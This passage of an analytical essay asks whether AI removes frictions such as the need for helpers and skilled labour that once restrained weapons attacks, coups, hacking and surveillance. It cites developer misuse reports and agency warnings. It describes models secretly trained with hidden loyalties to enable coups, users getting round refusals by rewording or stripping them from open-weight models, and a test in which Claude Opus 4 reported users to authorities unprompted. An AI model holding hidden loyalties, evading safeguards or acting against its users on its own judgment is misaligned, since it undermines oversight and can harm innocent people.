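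For now, the main public evidence comes from developers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 that September uses two thresholds. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It meets the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of these kinds.

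Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold, but calls this a conservative choice because it is hard to be sure. The choice means that Anthropic applies stronger protections, not that anyone has seen people with basic training succeed. The company concluded that the model had not passed the higher threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor calibration, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

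That last weakness is a smaller problem for experts than for novices. A September 2026 test suggests another reason why experts may gain more. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

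According to Reilly and colleagues, the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a beginner would not know one was needed.

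## The need for helpers

Someone who lacks an expert's judgment can try to recruit an expert. Until recently, recruiting people was the only way to carry out a large harmful project, because one person has neither the time nor the range of skills to do all the work. A weapons programme employs people to design, build, buy, transport and guard things. A seizure of power requires soldiers who will occupy buildings and officials who will keep the government running. Some of the know-how also exists only in teams and is lost when they break up.

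Every helper is a risk to the person in charge, since a helper can refuse to take part or inform on the others. Hiding from the authorities also makes an organisation worse at learning, because members who can't talk freely struggle to correct one another's mistakes. A state can reduce these problems with money and force, while a group has to rely mostly on persuasion. Someone working alone avoids most of them, but can do only what one person can do.

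### Refusal

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building, with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters planned to storm the building on the second night, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, refused to take part, and several army commanders stalled. The attack never happened, and the coup collapsed the next day.

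Much of this account comes from the officers themselves, who had good reason to say afterwards that they had refused. The plotters also hesitated to give a clear order. But although they formally commanded most of the country's armed forces, they could not get a unit to attack a building defended mainly by civilians.

A refusal has less effect if someone else can take over. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against pro-democracy protesters. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison, and his soldiers took part in the killings that June under other officers. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb, and the work continued without him.

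Leaders can also prevent refusals by not telling people what they are working on. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers learned only after the attack on Hiroshima that they had been helping to make a bomb. Refusal is therefore a stronger restraint on open acts, such as firing on a crowd, than on secret projects that leaders can divide into harmless-looking jobs.

### Informing

A single informer can stop a plot. In 2015 Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, went to Ukraine and offered a soldier €16,000 for guns and explosives. The soldier told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in May 2016. He had planned 15 attacks during that summer's European football championship, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang's *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars could add to the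 risks from AI. A Ukrainian court convicted him in 2018.

Recruiting is especially risky for plotters with extreme aims. In 1972 two college students in Chicago planned to poison most of humanity and start again with a small chosen group. They needed recruits, and some of the recruits went to the police.

People who work alone may still have relatives who become suspicious. Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, had no accomplices and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Agents found him in 1996 because his brother had recognised his ideas in a manifesto that newspapers published.

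### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, founded by Shoko Asahara in the 1980s, had many helpers. It had tens of thousands of members, and some estimates put its wealth above $1 billion. It was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most of them were young and inexperienced.

The sect released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The second attack killed 13 people, or 14 including a victim who died in 2020. More than 5,000 people sought treatment, but many had mild symptoms or were only worried.

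These results fell far short of the apocalyptic war Asahara preached. The sect's biological programme cost about $10 million over six years, and no one is known to have died from it. As Rosenau noted in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), the programme failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation.

The most detailed explanation is in Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It draws on interviews with imprisoned members of the sect. Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) reprinted the study's main observations, several of which concern how the sect was run.

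Aum's leaders did most of the key work themselves, which helped keep the programme secret but excluded other members with useful skills. Asahara's authority made the programme easy to start and fund, but it also gave money and power to people who were badly placed to judge the work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the biodefence scholar who studied the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, adds that Aum punished failure severely, as the Soviet and Iraqi programmes did. In all three, staff sometimes reported false results to protect themselves.

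A state can escape part of this conflict between secrecy and learning. Robert Oppenheimer let the Manhattan Project's scientists discuss their work freely with one another at Los Alamos, a guarded town in the desert. Aum had its own compounds but could not keep the police out of them.

The Japanese police were very slow to act, partly because no law specifically banned making poison gas. But even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, badly disrupted Aum's weapons work. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the threat of an inspection similarly disrupted programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union, where it could make them stop work, move equipment or destroy documents. Pressure can also hasten an attack, as when Aum attacked the subway partly to forestall a police raid.

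Members' refusals did little to restrain the sect. Once its top members had turned to violence, they persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. Danzig and colleagues found no evident resistance to the move from conventional weapons to chemical and biological ones, and repeated accidents did not stop the work.

Bad management cannot fully explain why the biological programme failed, because the chemical programme had the same leaders and secrecy, and it killed people. It is also hard to tell how much each organisational problem mattered, because the interviews took place more than a decade after the attacks, and Danzig and colleagues warn that their account has gaps. They also point out that the sect failed repeatedly before it succeeded, so a group's early failures are not a reason to stop worrying about it.

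### How little most groups achieved

Most groups that sought chemical or biological weapons achieved much less than Aum. Tucker's *Toxic Terror* (2000) uses court documents, interviews and declassified files to examine twelve groups and individuals who allegedly acquired or used such weapons between 1946 and 1998. Only three caused large numbers of casualties.

One of the three was a commune in Oregon whose members followed the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh. In 1984 some of them contaminated food in local restaurants, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody. Investigators at first blamed poor hygiene. They established the truth about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides. He did inform on them, but too late to prevent the attack.

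Later counts show a similar pattern. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 review that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of them, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. The review also listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, with one death in total. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a lower figure of 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019. The totals depend on what counts as an attack, and some lists include hoaxes and threats.

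Something kept these numbers low, but the counts do not show that it was the need for helpers. Many perpetrators lacked skill, and some may never have wanted to kill large numbers of people. The lists also omit undiscovered plots, including any that plotters abandoned because they could not find anyone to trust.

### Wish and ability

Another explanation for the low numbers is that people who want to commit such attacks seldom can. *Toxic Terror* reports that Robert Blitzer, formerly the FBI's head of domestic counterterrorism, told Congress in 1998 that the perpetrators of domestic incidents were generally either mentally unstable loners with a grievance or right-wing extremists. Neither description suggests someone who could easily assemble a team of specialists.

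In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and suggests that "ability and motive may even be negatively correlated", meaning that people with the ability are less likely than others to have the motive. He argues that someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality, and a lot to lose. Training for years among colleagues who find such weapons abhorrent may also lead people to share that view, although Amodei does not make this point.

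Few people would have both the wish and the ability to cause mass death even if the two were unrelated, as long as each was rare. If one person in a million had the wish and one in a thousand had the skill, one in a billion would have both, or about eight people in the world. The number would be smaller if skilled people were less likely than others to have the wish.

Amodei acknowledges exceptions, including Kaczynski, Aum and Bruce Ivins, the scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters. Kaczynski is a weak counterexample, because his mathematical training had little to do with making bombs. Ivins is a much better one if the FBI was right. He had long experience and a career to lose, and his job gave him access to anthrax, so he would have needed no helpers. But the case against him never went to trial, and the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in a review that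 the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

Other trained insiders certainly caused harm. In 1996 a hospital laboratory worker in Texas deliberately infected colleagues with bacteria from the laboratory's collection, and a dozen fell ill. An official inquiry found that the British doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 patients over more than two decades. Medicine selects and socialises its members about as thoroughly as any profession, and Shipman's standing as a doctor made people less likely to suspect him.

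Education does not seem to keep people out of violent movements either. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists. Amodei's answer to such evidence is that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will be capable, even if most people with the motive are not. That is a good explanation for who carries out successful attacks, but a weaker one for who joins a movement, unless the movement selects recruits for their skills.

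Aum shows another way people can come to have both the motive and the ability to kill. Many of its scientists probably had no intention of killing anyone when they joined, and the sect gave them a motive afterwards. Ikuo Hayashi, one of the men who released gas on the subway, was a heart surgeon.

No one seems to have measured the correlation directly. Amodei is probably right that few highly trained people want to cause mass death, since many thousands have had relevant skills and very few have tried. But the exceptions show that training does not reliably prevent murder, and a recruiter can undo some of its effects.

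Amodei's main fear is that AI will give a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist. The objection he takes most seriously is that such people may not use that ability, because the work could take months even with a model's guidance and most of them lack the patience. He considers this a flimsy protection. How long it lasts depends on how much of the work a model can do. A user who has to persevere for months still needs some of the discipline that professional training selects for, but an agent that did most of the work would remove that requirement too.

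### Advice without a witness

A potential attacker who needs advice has traditionally had two sources, manuals and human mentors. A manual is private but cannot answer questions or adjust to the reader's circumstances. A mentor can do both but may be an informer or under surveillance. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the adaptability of a mentor with "the operational security of working alone".

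Aum's leaders could have consulted a model on subjects they did not understand without letting another member into the secret. Fear of punishment also wouldn't keep bad results out of a model's answers, although those answers may be slanted toward what users want to hear. But a model could not have stopped Asahara from putting the wrong people in charge or ignoring good advice.

Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts, the share that succeed, and the damage per success. They see a "realistic possibility" (about 40% to 50% on the British intelligence scale they use) that AI planning help will increase attempts and success rates in the near term. They expect both increases to become likely as agents improve.

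They think planning help is unlikely, for now, to make successful attacks more destructive. Attackers with a plan must still acquire materials, build what they need and get past security, and carrying out an attack in the physical world is still what agents do worst. All these judgments are about the direction of change, not its size, and they rest on the assumption that violent groups get access to sufficiently capable models.

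The evidence so far is mixed. Several people used AI while planning attacks in 2025, but Kempkey and colleagues found little sign that it improved the results. They also point out that anyone has been able to find bomb-making manuals for decades, yet sophisticated attacks have not become much more common. This is only partly reassuring, because a manual can't adapt as a model can.

Violent groups still learn a lot from other people. Kempkey and colleagues cite a finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back and joined a plot at home, but that plots involving these veterans were more likely to kill. Members of Latin American drug cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to use drones in combat. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports, so the training cannot explain the rise. But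 if the reports are true, the cartels valued battlefield experience even though instructions and software were available elsewhere.

AI may reduce the number of helpers a group needs without reducing it to zero. The Yemeni missile cell that used Claude in place of software engineers had fewer people to recruit and trust, but still relied on members who could build and launch a rocket.

Models could also help separate groups find partners and plan together. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups through training, weapons and money, and Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI could shorten such a process by taking over routine communication and logistics. They are less confident in this than in their other predictions about terrorism, because they know of no case in which AI enabled cooperation that was not possible before. Better communication also does not replace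 weapons and money, which were much of what Iran provided.

### Power without willing soldiers

The need for willing helpers restrains rulers more than most frictions do. A government can pay for factories and experts, but it still depends on soldiers and officials who might disobey. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive autocracies can be today, and that AI could remove the limit.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published a paper with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson discusses it in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson and his co-authors argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, and that sufficiently advanced AI could replace them. A head of state might openly deploy military and administrative systems that obey no one else. Someone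 at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve one person, and the government might then adopt it without knowing this. A few people could also have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking.

The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had plenty of tanks but too few people willing to use them against a crowd. If they could have controlled the tanks without crews, the refusal of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, to storm the Russian parliament building would have mattered much less.

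Every army still needs soldiers. By 2025 a single Ukrainian operator could choose a target for a group of drones, and the drones would coordinate the strike themselves, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Such systems reduce the number of people needed for each attack, but people still had to choose the target and maintain, arm and launch the drones. New rulers also need civil servants to keep working and the public to accept them, or at least not resist. AI would have to take over much of the work of government and the economy before new rulers could ignore both groups.

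The power to refuse could also pass to the people needed to train the models, connect them to weapons and keep the data centres running. An engineer who discovered that a military system had a hidden loyalty could tell the public or refuse to install it. But there are far fewer such engineers than soldiers, and a hidden loyalty is designed to be hard to find. Unlike an infantryman ordered to fire on a crowd, an engineer working on one part of a system may not know what the whole is for.

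### When the helper is a company's model

A commercial AI service can expose a plotter much as a human helper can, because the company may keep a record of the conversation, which can be better evidence than an informer's memory. After an American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police found that he had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing the attack. By then the record could only help the investigation, but monitoring can also reveal a project while it is still under way, as the Yemeni case showed.

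Companies also train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. A model's refusal is a weaker restraint than a person's if it has no further consequences. Someone who approaches the wrong chemist may face a police investigation, but someone refused by a model can often reword the question or try another service. The difference shrinks if the company reviews refused requests and closes accounts.

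It is less certain that an AI company would report a plotter to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. Those reviewers see only what the user typed and may not be able to tell whether the user was serious. A human accomplice who has known the plotter for months is much better able to judge.

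Some models have tried to report users without being asked. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing in tests that gave it access to email and told it to act boldly. Anthropic had not intended this and advised caution, since a model may misread incomplete evidence and accuse an innocent person, so it is unclear whether companies will want models to do this in ordinary use.

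None of these checks reliably applies to an open-weight model on a private computer. No company receives the conversations, and a user with some technical skill can often remove the model's tendency to refuse. Suppliers, neighbours and relatives are then the people most likely to notice a plotter, as in Kaczynski's case.

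## Skilled labour in hacking and surveillance

Hacking and surveillance are the clearest test of whether AI removes an implicit friction, because almost all the work happens on a computer. A hacker needs no factory, rare material or laboratory skills. Apart from law and conscience, the price of expert time kept most people from breaking into a company's network or tracking thousands of strangers.

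Skilled hacking and surveillance could be very expensive. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought software flaws and resold them to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for one way of breaking into Android phones. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents. Most individuals and small groups could not afford such costs, and even governments, which could, had to choose whom to target.

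Copying software already took almost no effort, which is how NotPetya reached so many companies. But an attacker who wanted to rob or spy on a particular organisation had to study its systems, and then start again with the next victim. Even with this friction, lone hackers could do serious damage long before AI. In 2000, a 15-year-old Canadian knocked the websites of Yahoo, Amazon and CNN offline.

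### Campaigns by very few people

In the same 2026 misuse report that describes the weapons cases, Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state hacking operations and individuals. The evidence comes from cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims. Anthropic believes each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the operations, models carried out or coordinated much of the intrusion, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

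The political hacker appears to have worked alone. This person attacked European parties, news organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from one victim, including people's political opinions.

The comparison with a year earlier is the judgment of experienced investigators. Nobody ran the same campaigns without AI or counted the hours saved. Like the weapons cases, these campaigns were the most notable Anthropic had found, not typical ones.

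Not all the operators were beginners. Two members of one group were computing students, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. The cases are therefore better evidence that a few people can do the work of many than that unskilled people can do the work of experts. Similarly, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributed the growing danger to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

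Cheaper labour may also weaken deterrence. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, and Anthropic says this sign is no longer reliable. A government that cannot tell whether a foreign intelligence service or a student attacked it will find it harder to threaten retaliation.

### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

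This does not mean that hacking in general became riskier by that amount, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also does not predict whether an attack would succeed. Because it includes the model's contribution, it can rise when models improve even if the same people attack the same victims.

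Guru and colleagues found that users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28). Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in that score (0.28 squared). If expertise still largely determined who was dangerous, the correlation would probably be stronger. But it is hard to judge people's skill from how they use a model, and errors in those judgments would also weaken the correlation. There is also no equivalent figure from before AI for comparison.

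Most of these users wanted help preparing for attacks. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used the model to get further into a network they had already entered, and their average score was nearly ten points above the overall average. But in the second six months, more people of low or moderate skill asked for help during live operations. One would expect this change if models were replacing expertise, although this study cannot show how many of those people would have managed without a model.

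### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC warned organisations of "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, in a blog post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

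The link to AI is direct here because the agency believed the attacks it described used AI. The size of the rise is unclear because the agency's statement, as Martin reports it, contains no count. The total number of attacks may not have risen as much, since some attackers may only have automated what they used to do by hand. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in the discovery of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

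On 5 December the FBI issued a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical sectors including government and law enforcement. A presidential order tells American agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not name the American agencies that were targets or say who was responsible. Another American agency, which helps to protect civilian government networks, said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements are good evidence that the attacks are real and widespread, but they cannot be used to calculate how often attacks occur.

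Companies in Japan must report certain leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, a government regulator. The commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorised Access* gives the number of reports it received in 2026. The daily averages below are based on its figures.

| Month | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
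| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the entire previous financial year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

Companies file these reports, however, so one attack can produce many of them. If a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same incident, and an attack on a cloud service can affect all of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story, describes a single attack in November that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, well over twice the October figure. The October jump could therefore reflect a few attacks on widely used services, a larger number of attacks, or both. The figures are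 also preliminary and exclude banks and telecoms companies, which report to other authorities.

A private survey cited in the same Jiji story counted 237 data breach cases in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. Until the summer, there had been fewer than ten cases a month at such providers. So attacks on providers increased, and the number of companies affected probably increased more.

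*Double Trouble* says many of the Japanese breaches are thought to have involved AI, but how many did is unknown. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it possible that attackers used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *Similar Cyberattacks May Continue* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The British, American and Japanese warnings all date the change to September or October, which makes coincidence less likely. But the warnings are not fully independent, because the British and American agencies share intelligence, and investigators who have read one warning are more likely to look for AI in the next attack. AI probably increased the number of attacks that autumn, but no published figures show by how much, or how much additional harm resulted.

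### Familiar weaknesses

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the risk was rising because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". According to Martin, the agency also said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new, that the attacks were still easy to detect, and that established good practice could prevent nearly all of them. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals.

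This is reassuring about the remedy but less so about the friction. If the weaknesses are old, something must have kept attackers from exploiting more of them before, most likely the time it took to find them. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can find in minutes. Many organisations in effect relied on being too obscure or unprofitable for a skilled person to bother with. Like the privacy of paper court files, this protection was free and depended on other people's labour being expensive.

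Good security practice is a deliberate safeguard that can replace the protection provided by a shortage of skilled hackers, but each organisation has to pay for it and maintain it. Banks already do this, whereas a small charity or local council may have neither the staff nor the money. Such organisations were probably among those that benefited most from being overlooked by attackers.

The agency's description may also not apply to the most capable attackers. Anthropic reported that one group had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a security product. In early December the NCSC itself published a post with a more urgent title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations.

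### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. By November 2026 large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Software companies also have an advantage over attackers because they have full access to their own code and can repair a flaw for all their customers at once. AI developers can also give trusted defenders access that they deny to others.

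However, a repair protects only those who install it. Installing one can interrupt a hospital's or factory's work, so someone usually has to test it first. If AI increases the number of repairs faster than organisations can test and install them, a shortage of skilled labour will hold back defenders more than attackers.

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Defence often has no such signal. It also takes place on the systems the defender is trying to protect, so a mistaken change can cause the same kind of shutdown as an attack. A person therefore has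 to consider each important change and take responsibility for it.

This convincingly explains why defenders automate more slowly, but it is a weaker reason to expect attackers to keep their advantage, because finding a flaw and checking a repair on a test system also give fairly clear results. Chismon presents the problem as temporary. He recommends that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports for human analysts, and judge other uses partly by how easily someone could undo a mistake. The British government is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in its networks, but Chismon says such systems are not ready to be relied on.

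### Surveillance by expensive analysts

Much information about people is public, for sale, or already in an intelligence agency's files. Anthropic argues that what protects many people from searches of this information is "not secrecy so much as cost". One post might mention a street, another account might use the same joke, and a photograph might show a recognisable building. Connecting these details used to take a trained analyst many hours, so analysts did it only for people who seemed important enough. Surden made much the same argument about court records, though there the labour was in finding the documents rather than understanding them.

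If models can do this work cheaply, individuals and small groups, such as a stalker or a criminal gang, can attempt investigations they could never have afforded. Governments can also go through data they collected but never had the staff to examine. The second change may affect more people, because governments hold far more data.

With AI, a government would also need fewer analysts to run a surveillance programme, so fewer people would be able to expose it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of its surveillance to journalists.

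### How fast and how well models do it

Anthropic tested several parts of this work. In one test, models read social media posts to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people were of interest to an investigation. The 200 tasks were set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical case file contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about 2.5 hours to read and much longer to analyse. Claude Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes on average.

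No human analysts took the test, so the 2.5 hours is an estimate of reading time based on the length of the text. Because it covers only reading, the comparison probably understates the time saved. It also does not show whether a careful analyst would have reached better conclusions. Another model wrote the posts, and Anthropic accepts that they were not fully realistic. The company therefore treats the results as a guide to differences between models, not as a measure of how they would perform in a real investigation.

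Accuracy matters especially when a search covers many people. Suppose a government looks for 100 protest organisers among a million people, using a system that finds all 100 but wrongly identifies 1% of everyone else. Its list will include about 10,000 innocent people. Someone has to check the list, so the government still needs some of the labour that surveillance required before AI, unless it is willing to punish innocent people.

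In another test, models estimated where 6,000 photographs were taken, without internet search or location data. Anthropic compared their results with published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of street scenes. The table gives the median error, so half of all guesses were closer than that distance and half were further away.

| Model or player group | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
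|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr, top 0.01% of players | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr, next division | 174 km | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr, Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at this task. That may be right, but the people and the models saw different pictures. The people could look around and move through the scene, which gave them more information, but they were playing a competitive game against the clock. The models were given photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where people may be more likely to post famous places, and Anthropic had removed pictures that nobody could locate. A fair comparison would need to give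 people and models the same photographs.

A median error of 37 km is small enough to identify a region but too large to find a person. For surveillance, the share of guesses within 1 km matters more, and the best model came that close on nearly a quarter of the photographs. Someone with several photographs of the same person would have several chances, although a guess is of limited use to an investigator who can't tell whether it is accurate.

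The last test used real Twitter posts from 2010. Models read one week of posts from each of 1,697 people and estimated where they lived, with limited use of a search tool. The median error ranged from 20 km for Mythos Preview to 31 km for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 at 26 km. Always guessing New York City would have produced a median error of 727 km. The models did not seem to have memorised the data, because when Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, none did better than the New York guess.

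At least one model reliably placed 135 people, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic considers 23 of these mostly lucky guesses. Of the other 112, most had named specific places, but 17 had revealed their location only through how they wrote and what they talked about. So a week of ordinary posts revealed roughly where about one person in fifteen lived. The true risk may be higher, because Anthropic restricted the searches to protect the users' privacy and an investigator would normally have more than a week of posts.

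The models' results differed much less on text than on photographs, and the median error of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was only about 6 km larger than the best model's. This suggests that the ability is already common, and that one company's restrictions on its own models would not prevent others from using it. None of the tests measured how much faster or more accurate an analyst becomes with a model, and none involved locating someone in real time.

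There is some evidence of actual use, as Anthropic's cases of misuse include surveillance systems that people built to identify and monitor dissidents. But successful surveillance is much harder to notice than a data breach, because the victims may never learn of it and no regulator receives a report. So public evidence of surveillance will probably lag further behind events than it does for hacking.

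How AI would help people under surveillance is also less clear. Anthropic says that AI can give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity, but that nobody yet understands well whether it can do the same for privacy. People could ask a model what a post reveals before they publish it, but they can do little about what they have already published, because others may have kept copies. People wrote the Twitter posts in the test 16 years earlier, when hardly anyone would have paid an analyst to read them.

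## The argument that AI removes the restraints, premise by premise

The main friction in hacking and surveillance was a shortage of skilled labour, and AI now supplies much of that labour. The worry that other dangerous technologies will follow rests on four premises:

1. Frictions did much of the work of restraining harmful use.
2. AI weakens important frictions.
3. The restraints that remain will not be enough.
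4. Nothing equivalent will replace the lost frictions unless people build it.

If all four premises are true, harmful use will grow unless someone introduces new safeguards. But they may hold for some weapons but not others, or for individuals but not states, so the argument needs testing case by case.

### Taboo, deterrence and lack of interest

Moral taboo, deterrence and simple lack of interest could also explain why people left a weapon unused.

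Friction explains very little about why Germany, Britain and the United States did not use poison gas against one another in the Second World War, since all three had the factories and large stocks. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that a moral taboo was part of the reason. He argued that gas was not obviously crueller than weapons that armies accept, and that the taboo grew out of particular historical events. One was an international declaration of 1899, which banned shells designed to spread poison gas at a time when no army relied on them.

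Deterrence seems to have mattered at least as much. Nazi Germany murdered more than a million people in gas chambers, so its leaders can hardly have had moral objections to gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, all against opponents that could not retaliate on the same scale. These cases do not refute Price, because a norm that some governments break may still restrain others. Italy and Iraq also tried to hide or excuse their use of gas, which suggests they knew the norm existed.

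Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, makes a similar case about nuclear weapons, starting with wars in which fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain the restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although neither opponent had any. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Tannenwald defines the taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, not as non-use itself, because otherwise the taboo would only restate what it is supposed to explain. She thinks the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, but does not claim that it accounts for most of the restraint.

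Tannenwald tests the taboo against material causes, some of which are frictions, such as a shortage of bombs or of the means to deliver them. Shortages may have contributed to American restraint in the first years after 1945, and Tannenwald accepts that the norm was not yet strong enough then to count as a taboo. They cannot explain restraint in Vietnam or the Gulf War, because by then the United States had thousands of warheads.

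An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that deterrence restrained Cold War leaders, who never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike because retaliation would follow. This explanation fits confrontations between the superpowers, such as the Cuban missile crisis, better than wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

These explanations are mainly about governments that already had a weapon. Friction has more to do with who acquires one, though it does not fully explain which rich countries did. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once assumed they would get nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald points out that deterrence alone does not explain why so many states that could have built them chose not to.

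Taboo and deterrence do less to explain why individuals and small groups have killed so few people with such weapons, which leaves friction and lack of interest as the remaining explanations. An attacker who expects to die or remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, and one who wants mass death has already rejected the taboo.

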